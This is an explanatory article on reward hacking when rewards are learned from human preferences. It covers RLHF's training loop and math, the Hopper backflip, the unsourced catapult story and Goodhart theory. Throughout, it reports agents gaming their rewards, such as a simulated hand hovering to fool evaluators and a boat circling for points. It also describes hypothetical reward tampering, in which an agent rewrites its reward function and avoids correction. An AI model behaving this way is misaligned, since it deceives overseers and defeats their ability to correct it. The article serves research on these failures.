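# Reward hacking when the reward is learned from human preferences: the backflip, the catapult and periodic human checking

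## How a reward is learned from human preferences, and what hacking it means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a physics simulator. After each action it receives an observation, such as the next frame of the game, and a number called the reward. A training algorithm then changes the agent so that actions that tended to bring more reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, given what it has observed so far. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

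Reinforcement learning needs the goal of a task expressed as a number. In an Atari game, the score can serve as that number, but most tasks that people care about have no score. According to Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, the goal of such a task is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions.

Anyone can tell from two seconds of video whether Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has done a backflip. Writing a reward formula for a backflip is much harder, because the formula has to use quantities from the simulator, such as positions, angles and speeds. A formula that rewards only backward rotation also rewards a robot for rolling along the floor. Adding a reward for height still doesn't require the robot to land upright. Each added term closes one gap, but the person writing the formula has to think of every gap in advance.

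People miss these gaps even with much simpler goals. One team wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over so that its bottom face was on top. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that a better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

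An agent can also learn from demonstrations, but only if someone can perform the task, and few people can steer a one-legged body through a flip. Alternatively, a person could watch the agent and reward it directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) rejected this as too expensive, because these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they had people judge a small sample of the behaviour, trained a second neural network, called the reward model, to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as the reward.

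In this arrangement, the reward model learns from people what to achieve, and the agent works out how to achieve it by trial and error. The approach rests on two assumptions, either of which can fail while the other holds. Leike and colleagues state both: a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

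### The training loop

The method of Christiano and colleagues keeps two networks, the policy and the reward model, and updates them through three processes that run in parallel:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program takes pairs of short clips from that behaviour and sends them to a person, who says which clip is better.
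3. A supervised-learning step refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.

The first process passes behaviour to the second, the second passes answers to the third, and the third passes the updated reward model back to the first.

The agent never receives the true reward, meaning what the people wanted or, in an experiment, the measure that stands for it. Simulators often end an episode when the robot falls over, and the ending alone reveals something about the goal, so Christiano and colleagues removed such endings. They also chose training algorithms that can handle a changing reward, because the reward model keeps changing while the agent trains on it.

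The clips lasted one to two seconds. The person could prefer either clip, call a tie, or say the pair couldn't be compared, in which case the program left the pair out of the data. People took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers chose which pairs to show by training several reward models (usually three) on different random samples of the answers and picking the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and it hurt performance in some tasks.

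*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, estimates that a person has to review only around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. This makes the method appealing but also vulnerable, since only the reward model evaluates the other 99.9%.

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already have a score, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the outcome. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agent close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning on the score itself. They also ran a simulated labeller, a program that answers each comparison using the score. Depending on the task, real people were between half as efficient as this program and equally efficient, except on a robot called Ant, where people did clearly better. The instructions for Ant had asked them to prefer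 clips in which the robot was standing upright, which helped.

The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers per game, the agent learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but it never beat the first level of Qbert. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so small differences between people and the simulated labeller are weak evidence. The results still support, reasonably well, the broader finding that a few hours of non-expert judgement can replace a reward function on tasks of this size. The same loop also taught Hopper to do a backflip, for which no reward function existed, with about 900 answers.

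### From choices to a score

A person's answer is a choice between two clips, while the agent needs a number at every step. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to infer scores from pairwise preferences. It treats the reward as a hidden quantity that explains the choices. Add up the predicted reward $\hat r$ over all the steps of clip $\sigma^1$, do the same for clip $\sigma^2$, and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

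$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)},$$

where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and the action at step $t$.

Suppose the two sums are 2 and 1. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or 73%. Equal sums give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the predicted chance that one beats the other, and adding a hundred points to everybody's rating would not change the predictions. Comparisons therefore do not determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues normalized the reward model's output to an average of zero before training the agent on it.

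Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ to make the observed answers as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{i} \big(m_i \ln p_i + (1-m_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip of pair $i$, and the sum runs over all the pairs judged so far. The number $m_i$ records the answer: 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and one half for a tie. In the worked case, choosing the first clip gives a loss of $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ and choosing the second gives $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is as large as the prediction error. If the person chose the first clip, its size is 0.27 and training widens the gap; if they chose the second, its size is 0.73 and training narrows it.

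People also make mistakes. Under the formula alone, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, so one careless click on an obvious pair would carry a huge penalty. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This turns the 73% into 71% and stops any prediction from rising above 95%.

A person judges a whole clip without marking which moments made it better, so the reward model has to infer the reward for each step from many comparisons. It can end up rewarding something that merely tended to appear in the clips people preferred. A more serious problem is that the reward model is trained only on clips that people compared. It still outputs a reward for behaviour unlike anything in those clips, and the algorithm trains the agent on that reward even though no human judgment has tested it.

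Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the robotics tasks, even when a program supplied the exact total reward of each clip, a reward model that learned to predict those totals did much worse than one that learned from comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much. On Atari, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

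The method became the standard way to train chat models, with a language model as the agent and written answers in place of clips. This version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called it the central method for fine-tuning the best of these models. In 2026 it is still used, but as one stage among several. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers.

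### What counts as hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five practical research problems. It defines reward hacking as a clever, easy solution that formally maximises the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can shut off its cameras. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes. If the designer noticed that clean offices use up a lot of bleach and rewarded bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. None of these behaviours involves a malfunction in the learning algorithm, which has only the reward to guide it.

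An agent with a learned reward is reward hacking when its behaviour raises the reward used in training but fails the true reward. Both conditions must hold, so an agent that falls over and scores badly is incompetent rather than hacking. Unexpected behaviour that people welcome is not hacking either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts in its second game against Lee Sedol. They concede that there is no objective way to distinguish good surprises from bad ones. Somebody has to say what the goal was, which is why many experiments on reward hacking use tasks with a known score.

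Reward hacking is closely related to specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". By 2020 they had gathered around 60 examples. Their "specification" includes the training environment as well as the reward, so they also count a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead exploited the physics simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

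The way to fix a reward hack depends on where the fault lies. In the Lego case, the fault was in a reward formula that somebody wrote by hand. A well-known boat-racing agent also had a handwritten formula, which rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to circle through the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The fix in such cases is to write a better formula.

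With a learned reward, the fault can lie in the reward model. People can tell a good clip from a bad one, but the model predicts their verdict wrongly, typically on behaviour that was rare in its training data. Leike and colleagues reported this kind of hacking in 2017, in runs where human feedback stopped early. Showing the clip to a person reveals the error, because the person rejects it. That rejection is also new training data, and Krakovna and colleagues note that additional feedback can correct an agent's exploitation of such errors.

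The fault can also lie in the human judgement that the reward model learns from. In one experiment, an agent was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated hand. It learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluator. In such a case the reward model may predict its evaluators perfectly, since they do approve of the clip, and each further approval strengthens the wrong behaviour. The training feedback is the same as it would be for a real grasp, so finding the failure takes a measure of the true reward that doesn't depend on what those evaluators see.

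Casper and colleagues class the hand as a tractable problem, presumably because a second camera angle would have exposed the trick. In general, though, a reward model learns what people approve of, and an agent can exploit any difference between that and what is good. They argue that no improvement within RLHF can fully remove this problem.

Reward tampering differs from the boat, block and hand examples, where the agent got a high reward without interfering with the system that produces it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reserves "tampering" for inappropriate influence on that system: the program that computes the reward, the information it receives about the world, or the feedback that updates it. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular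 sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. The paper also gives a hypothetical example in which an agent is supposed to learn whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, but instead rewrites its own reward function and avoids correction.

Amodei and colleagues treat tampering, under the older name "wireheading", as one form of reward hacking, while Everitt and colleagues exclude the mere gaming of a reward function from tampering. Separating the two is more practical, because a more accurate reward model does not protect against an agent that can overwrite it. The border is not perfectly sharp, though. Amodei and colleagues offer a cleaning robot that shuts off its cameras as a standard case of hacking, but under the definition of Everitt and colleagues it is tampering, because the robot corrupts the information on which its reward depends. In the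 early preference experiments, the agents could not tamper with the reward program itself, since they could move only simulated joints or game controls and had no access to the reward model's weights or the stored answers.

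## Demonstrations and anecdotes: the backflip and the catapult

### The backflip

The best-known demonstration of learning from human preferences is the backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Christiano and colleagues taught it with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. They made the comparisons themselves rather than using contractors. The trained robot repeatedly flips backwards and lands upright.

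The agent practised for much longer than anyone watched. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time. Each clip in the robotics experiments lasted 1.5 seconds, so 900 pairs of clips make at most 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of the 70 hours.

The researchers taught two other behaviours that had no score. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In the Atari racing game Enduro, where the score rewards passing other cars, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with them. It did so for much of each episode, but made mistakes when the background changed.

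People wanted a backflip and the robot did backflips, so this was not reward hacking. People retelling the story sometimes mistake the backflip for a hack, perhaps because the same project produced real ones, such as the hand that hovered in front of an object and a Pong agent that kept rallies going without scoring.

The backflip supports the assumption that judging an outcome can be easier than producing it. Jan Leike, one of the method's developers, said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that he can tell from a video whether an agent is doing a backflip, but can't do one himself. But a backflip is a very favourable case, because it lasts about a second, all of it is visible, and people agree on what it looks like. The method did worse in the Atari game Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suspected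 this was because short clips were confusing and hard to evaluate.

### The reward that OpenAI wrote by hand

In their paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function for behaviours like the backflip. OpenAI nevertheless published one with its announcement, after spending two hours on writing it. In mathematical notation, the reward at each step is

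$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,s).$$

Here $b$ is how fast the robot's torso is rotating backwards, and $h$ is the torso's height. The term $p$ measures the effort of the joints. It is the sum, over the three joints, of the agent's command to the motor multiplied by the joint's turning speed. It is positive when the motors drive the movement and negative when they brake it. The last term, $s$, is how fast the robot is drifting backwards.

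The reward depends mainly on backward spin, $b$. Added up over time, $b$ gives the total angle through which the robot has turned, so the agent earns more by turning over more often. The other three terms only scale that reward, so a robot that jumps on the spot or slides backwards without spinning ($b = 0$) earns nothing.

Suppose Hopper is spinning backwards at 5 radians per second, with $p$ and $s$ both at zero. If its torso is 1.25 metres up, roughly standing height, the reward is $5 \times 1.375 = 6.9$. If it is rolling along the floor with its torso 0.2 metres up, the reward is $5 \times 1.06 = 5.3$. Because of the height term, a flip earns more than a roll at the same speed, but the roll still earns more than three quarters as much.

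The formula has no term for landing, and it omits the torso's angle and the foot's position, so a robot landing on its foot can earn the same reward at that moment as one landing on its back. The agent still learned to backflip with this formula, presumably because a robot that collapses on landing has trouble pushing off for the next flip.

OpenAI described the result as "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. This is weak evidence that comparisons work better than formulas, because it rests on a look at two animations. The researchers had also trained one of the robots on their own preferences, so we would expect them to like it more. And they could have spent a third hour adding a reward for landing upright. But the comparison does show one advantage of human feedback, which is that a person who sees a bad landing can reject it without having thought about landings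 beforehand.

### Where the catapult story comes from

In the catapult story, people also ask for a backflip, but the agent learns to fling its body through the air like a catapult, and the reward model scores this as a good flip. No known published experiment reports this behavior in an agent trained on human preferences, so the story can illustrate reward hacking but is not a citable result.

If the catapult had happened, it would probably appear in collections of such cases. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a 2024 copy of the public list that Krakovna started, has 62 entries, and none describes the catapult. In five entries, an agent exploited a reward learned from human feedback. Two of these are the hovering hand and the Pong rallies. The other three come from the Atari games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward model rewarded actions that seemed about to succeed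 but didn't.

A newer collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't contain the missing source either. It includes 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of which researchers recounted for the first time. Six are about agents that exploited a reward or score function, and the only one of those six that involves human feedback is again the hovering hand.

Many stories of this kind used to circulate only by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) warned in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that stories passed on this way are prone to error, and they asked researchers for first-hand accounts they could check. The origin of the catapult story is unknown, but it may be a blend of several real cases.

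The story is at least plausible. For Hopper's ordinary task of moving right, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clips, to prefer the one in which the robot's centre moved further right, and to break ties by height. Under these instructions, a robot that dived to the right would beat one that hopped carefully, if the clip ended before the crash. There is no report that Hopper learned to dive.

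### The nearest documented cases

The closest matches come from digital evolution, in which a program creates a population of simulated creatures and scores each one with a formula called a fitness function. The program then copies the best scorers with small random changes and repeats this for many generations. The fitness function has the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning.

In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks. As Lehman and colleagues recount, he first scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve to walk or slither. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, which made them fast for a moment. Some added a somersault to keep moving forward. Sims stopped this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began, so that falling from its starting height no longer raised its score.

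Sims also bred creatures to jump. Some knocked two corners of their bodies together, triggering an error in the simulator's collision code that threw them into the air. Of the documented cases, this one looks most like a body catapulting itself.

Peter Krcah (2008) also tried to breed jumpers, and ran into two loopholes in a row. The first fitness function was the maximum height of the creature's centre of gravity during the test. Most runs produced what Krcah wanted, creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. But occasionally a run produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still.

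Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had been lowest at the start. A tower that stands still scores nothing on this measure, because its lowest block never leaves the ground. The new creatures' jumps seemed to improve almost tenfold, but when Krcah watched the creatures, it was clear that they weren't jumping. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top, like a head. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and turned over, which swung the foot high into the air. A longer pole swings the foot higher, so the measure rewarded tall bodies instead of strong jumps.

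*Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vargas, Bhoite and Barati Farimani, 2019) does use the word "catapult", but there a robot arm catapults a box. The simulated arm had to move the box to a target on a table. In two of the three experiments, the target was out of the arm's reach, behind a wall 3 centimetres high or a ditch 2 centimetres deep. The agent received a reward of −1 for every step on which the box was not at the target, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasted 60 steps, or 2.76 seconds, so the worst possible total was −60.

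Vargas and colleagues expected the arm to learn to throw the box, but it first learned to punch the box against the table. The box was slightly flexible, and when the arm let go, it sprang over the barrier and onto the target. The agent observed the box's position, rotation and speed but not its elasticity, so it must have learned the effect by trial and error. Later in training, it also learned to grab and throw the box, which often earned more reward. Punching was easier to learn because throwing takes more skill with the gripper.

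In the third case, described by Dharna and colleagues, a simulated humanoid has to walk forward as fast as it can. The episode usually ends if the robot's torso drops below a set height, but Batra and colleagues (2024) removed that rule. Their algorithm searched for as many different gaits as possible, and they told gaits apart by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that a share of zero was impossible, since a walking robot has to put its feet down. The humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground.

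Researchers wrote the objective by hand in all of these experiments, so they aren't evidence about rewards learned from preferences. They do show that a simulated body has many shortcuts to a high score. Hopper's episodes didn't end after a fall either, so during the backflip training it could learn only from the researchers' comparisons that lying on the ground was worse than standing.

### When is it a hack, and when is it a good idea?

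Vargas and colleagues present the sprung box as a success, while Krcah's pole is a standard example of failure. Both agents found an unexpected way to score, so surprise doesn't distinguish the success from the failure. Creativity doesn't distinguish them either, because Lehman and colleagues call a solution creative if it is original and effective, and the pole was very effective at raising its score.

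In the 2019 interview, Leike distinguished such cases by whether the behaviour served the goal, as AlphaGo's Move 37 did and the boat's circling did not. Krakovna and colleagues add that the answer depends on why someone is training the agent. A researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a score may welcome a loophole as a sign that the algorithm is strong, but the same loophole is useless to someone who wants Lego blocks stacked.

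The sprung box was a good idea by Leike's standard, because Vargas and colleagues wanted the box on the target quickly and it got there. They had expected a throw but never asked for one. They had also deliberately avoided rewarding intermediate steps, because such rewards might have pushed the agent towards their own solution.

A small change to the goal would reverse this verdict. If the box is full of wine glasses, the same movement earns the same reward but is now reward hacking, because the owner wants the glasses intact and the reward formula doesn't account for them. If the arm is meant for a warehouse with stiff boxes, the agent has learned to rely on a springiness that exists only in the simulator, and the trick will fail on real boxes. Whether a behaviour is a hack depends partly on what people want from it, which a video of the arm doesn't show.

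The catapult is harder to judge, because every backflip involves launching a body into the air. Most people would probably accept it as a backflip, even with a strange take-off, if Hopper flung itself up, turned over backwards once and landed on its foot. They wouldn't if it crashed on its back, even if a reward model gave it a high score. The judgment depends largely on the landing, which OpenAI's handwritten formula also left out.

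When the reward is learned, showing the clip to the people who gave the feedback would settle the case of the crash. Showing a clip helps less when people hadn't decided what they wanted until they saw it.

Human feedback can also discourage a good strategy before the agent has developed it. A rater who thinks a robot arm should throw might have marked down the first clumsy punches, and the agent might never have learned to punch well. Christiano and colleagues reduced this risk by telling contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen", which directs attention to results. But a backflip needs a different instruction, because the style of the movement is part of the goal and the reward model should learn the rater's taste.

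These questions matter more as training algorithms improve. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak algorithm may never find a complicated loophole and settle for something close to the intended solution. A stronger one, trained on the same slightly wrong objective, can end up much further from the intended solution.

### What anecdotes can and cannot prove

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. Krcah's pole, for example, showed that a creature can get its lowest block far off the ground without jumping. The cases also help people who design rewards, since many loopholes are hard to think of in advance but obvious afterwards.

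Demonstrations and anecdotes provide almost no evidence of how often reward hacking occurs. Lehman and colleagues advertised for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody submitted runs in which a creature was bred to walk and did so as intended. Dharna and colleagues go too far when they write that creativity and mischief are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. That may be true, but they chose their 26 cases for being surprising, and they would need a count of all the runs to establish how common such cases are.

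Vargas and colleagues recorded about 500,000 test episodes for each experiment, which is plenty to measure how often their trained arm punched and how often it threw. But to measure how often training produces an arm that punches, they would have had to train many arms from scratch.

Anecdotes are somewhat better evidence about causes, because researchers usually try to fix the problem. In one anecdote collected by Dharna and colleagues, an agent played Pokémon Red and earned a reward for every screen that looked new. It stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing slightly different screens. When its developer raised how much a screen had to differ to count as new, the agent went off to explore, which is good evidence that the animations had kept it in town.

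Other cases remain unexplained. In a robotics experiment from the same collection, one program was supposed to set physical challenges for two agents, but it made things much harder for one of them. The researchers never fully worked out how it could tell the two agents apart. Even a successful fix explains only one loophole in one system. It doesn't show whether more human feedback, a larger reward model or a shorter training run would have prevented the problem. Finding out requires repeated runs that change only one of these factors at a time.

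The same limits apply to success stories. Hopper's backflip shows that about 900 human choices can be enough to teach a robot a movement that is hard to put into a formula. Christiano and colleagues published a video of the trained robot but no success rate over repeated training runs, so the demonstration does not show how often the same procedure would have produced a bad flip or a catapult.

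## Theory: why training finds the errors in a learned reward

An invented example shows how a reward model could score the catapult, which appears in no published experiment, above a real backflip. Suppose people compare clips of Hopper, some showing plain hops and some showing backflips of various heights. They prefer flips to hops and high flips to low ones, and every high, spinning jump they see happens to be a decent flip that lands on the foot. From their answers, the reward model learns to score a clip as the height of the jump in metres plus half a point per turn.

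Under this rule, a plain hop of 1 metre scores 1, and a proper backflip, 1.5 metres high with one turn, scores 2. Then the agent happens to launch itself 4 metres up, turn over twice and land on its head. This catapult scores 5, although its true reward is zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 3-point gap gives a predicted 95% chance that a person would choose the catapult over the backflip. The rule produces this wrong prediction even though it fits every answer that people gave.

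### Where the error comes from

The first cause is distribution shift. People judged hops and flips, but the agent now makes 4-metre launches, and none of their answers directly constrains how those are scored.

The usual check on a reward model is to test whether it predicts comparisons held out from training. This doesn't catch the problem, because the held-out comparisons come from the same kind of behaviour as the training ones. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how misleading this check can be. They used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons and predicted 93% to 98% of the held-out ones correctly.

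Agents trained on these reward models succeeded in 10% of attempts at reaching, 60% at feeding and 1% at scratching. Agents trained on the true reward managed 83%, 99% and 97%. Poor training of the agents can't explain the difference, because each reward model gave the agent trained on it a higher score than the agent trained on the true reward.

The feeding task also illustrates a second cause, which is that some features hardly vary in the labelled clips. Almost every clip showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. In those clips, "get closer to the mouth" and "move further towards the back of the head" produce the same ranking. The reward model learned something like the second rule, so the robot earned extra reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

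In the Hopper example, the landing is the feature that never varied, so a reward model that gives landings no weight fits the answers as well as one that gives them a huge weight. More clips of good landings would not help distinguish these models, but even one clip of a bad landing might. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) formalizes this problem by assuming that the learned and true rewards agree on some features and can differ by any amount on the others.

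Third, a comparison shows which option is better, but not by how much. As Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a reward of 10 against 11 yields the same label as 10 against 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it also gets comparisons with rewards in between. In the submarine game Seaquest, the comparisons didn't capture how much more valuable it was to collect all the divers and surface with them than to shoot enemies. This was one of two reasons the agent never learned to surface. In the Hopper example, people said that higher flips were better, but their answers don't show whether a fourth metre of height is worth as much as the first.

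Finally, a clip can be too short to show how a movement ends. Under normal gravity, a backflip that rises 1.5 metres lasts about 1.1 seconds, and a catapult that rises 4 metres lasts about 1.8 seconds. Hopper's clips lasted 1.5 seconds. A clip that began at take-off would show the whole backflip but cut off the catapult in mid-air, and people might well vote for the catapult. In that case, the reward model would predict their judgement correctly, and more clips of the same length would only reinforce the mistake.

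People can try to make up for short clips by rewarding whatever looks promising, but the agent can exploit this too. When Ibarz and colleagues had people judge Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent could then sometimes benefit from letting the ball go past and getting an easy hit after the restart.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a world with three states to prove that training on a learned reward can produce a very poor policy. The agent has to pass through a state where it loses 1 point per step to reach a state with a prize. If comparisons reflect how promising each state is, the intermediate state gets a high learned reward because the prize is next. An agent trained on that reward stays there forever and gets −1 per step. With a prize of 10 points and one particular setting of how easily the agent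 can move, the best policy would average 2.25.

### How training selects errors in its own favour

A reward model can underrate some behaviour and overrate other behaviour. Training makes the agent do more of whatever scores well, so it favours behaviour the model overrates.

Suppose ten behaviours are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest scorer will look about 1.5 points better than it is. With 1,000 behaviours, it will look about 3.2 points better, even though the reward model is just as accurate. Decision theorists call this overestimate the optimizer's curse.

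Selection can still be useful. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the highest-scoring of 1,000 behaviours will on average be 2.3 points better than a typical one, although its score will be 4.6 points higher. But the overestimate grows as the search widens. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that it has no upper limit when errors follow a normal distribution and a system picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers. The reward model's scores don't reveal the overestimate, since the chosen answer scores higher than a fresh one with probability *n*/(*n*+1), or 99.9% for 1,000 answers.

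Reinforcement learning doesn't choose from a finished list. It shifts probability towards high-scoring behaviour bit by bit, and developers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the best policy under the usual form of this penalty has a simple formula, known as exponential tilting:

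$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the starting probability of behaviour $x$, $\hat r(x)$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

Suppose half of Hopper's early attempts are hops and almost all the rest are proper flips, but one in 10,000 is a catapult. The 900 comparisons behind the real backflip used 1,800 clips. With catapults this rare, the chance that none of those clips contains one is about five in six. Suppose also that the reward model is exactly right about hops (1) and flips (2), and wrong only about the catapult (5 instead of 0). The formula then gives these results:

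| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of catapults | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.01% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 2.09 | 1.76 |
| 0.3 | 81% | 4.42 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 5.00 | 0.00 |

At first, training replaces hops with flips, so the average score and the true reward rise together. Someone watching the agent would see mostly better flips. Then catapults replace the flips, and the true reward collapses while the score rises faster than before. This can happen without the agent knowing about the reward model's weakness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about optimisation in general, where repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to make a rare error common.

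### Goodhart's law and rewards that cannot be hacked

This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the popular version of which is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, from his 1975 writing on British monetary policy, was that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

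*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty for rat tails. A tail was good evidence of a dead rat until the bounty led rat catchers to cut off the tails and release the rats to breed. Similarly, height and spin were good evidence of a backflip as long as nobody trained an agent to maximise them.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, so it doesn't settle whether a particular reward is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for an exact condition. They compare the true reward with a proxy, meaning any reward that stands in for it. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite ways:

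$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards of a policy under each function. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable. A tie under one of them doesn't count as a disagreement.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen. No set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy while being worse for the owner.

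That holds only while the robot makes definite choices. If it can also act at random, one policy might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. These policies score 0.6 and 0.5 under the proxy, but 0.6 and 1.5 under the owner's reward. The two rewards now rank the policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

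The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to every environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. The set of policies must contain an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because those sets also contain open sets.

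The result is more hopeful for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided that at least two policies differ in how often they visit each state and take each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this condition is too weak. The visit counts, treated as points in space, must also not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay level, so two non-constant rewards either agree completely or reverse each other. The correction rules out an unusual case and leaves the main theorem intact.

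Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A single pair of policies can make two rewards hackable, even if no training run would ever produce that pair. In their example, an agent that learns to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change and score badly on dishes, but it is very unlikely to discover how.

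In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated many small artificial environments, each with a true reward and a series of increasingly different proxies, and trained on the proxies with increasing strength. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that almost all of these pairs of true and proxy rewards were hackable, but the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how the rewards were drawn at random, so it isn't an estimate for reward models trained on human answers.

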